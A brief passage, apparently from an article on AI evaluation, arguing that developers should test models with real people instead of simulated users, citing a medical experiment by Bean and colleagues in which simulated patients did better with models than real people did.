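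Testing real people also takes longer than running an automated benchmark, so developers who release models every few months may prefer to simulate users. But in the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients did much better with the models than real people did, which is a reason not to simulate users.
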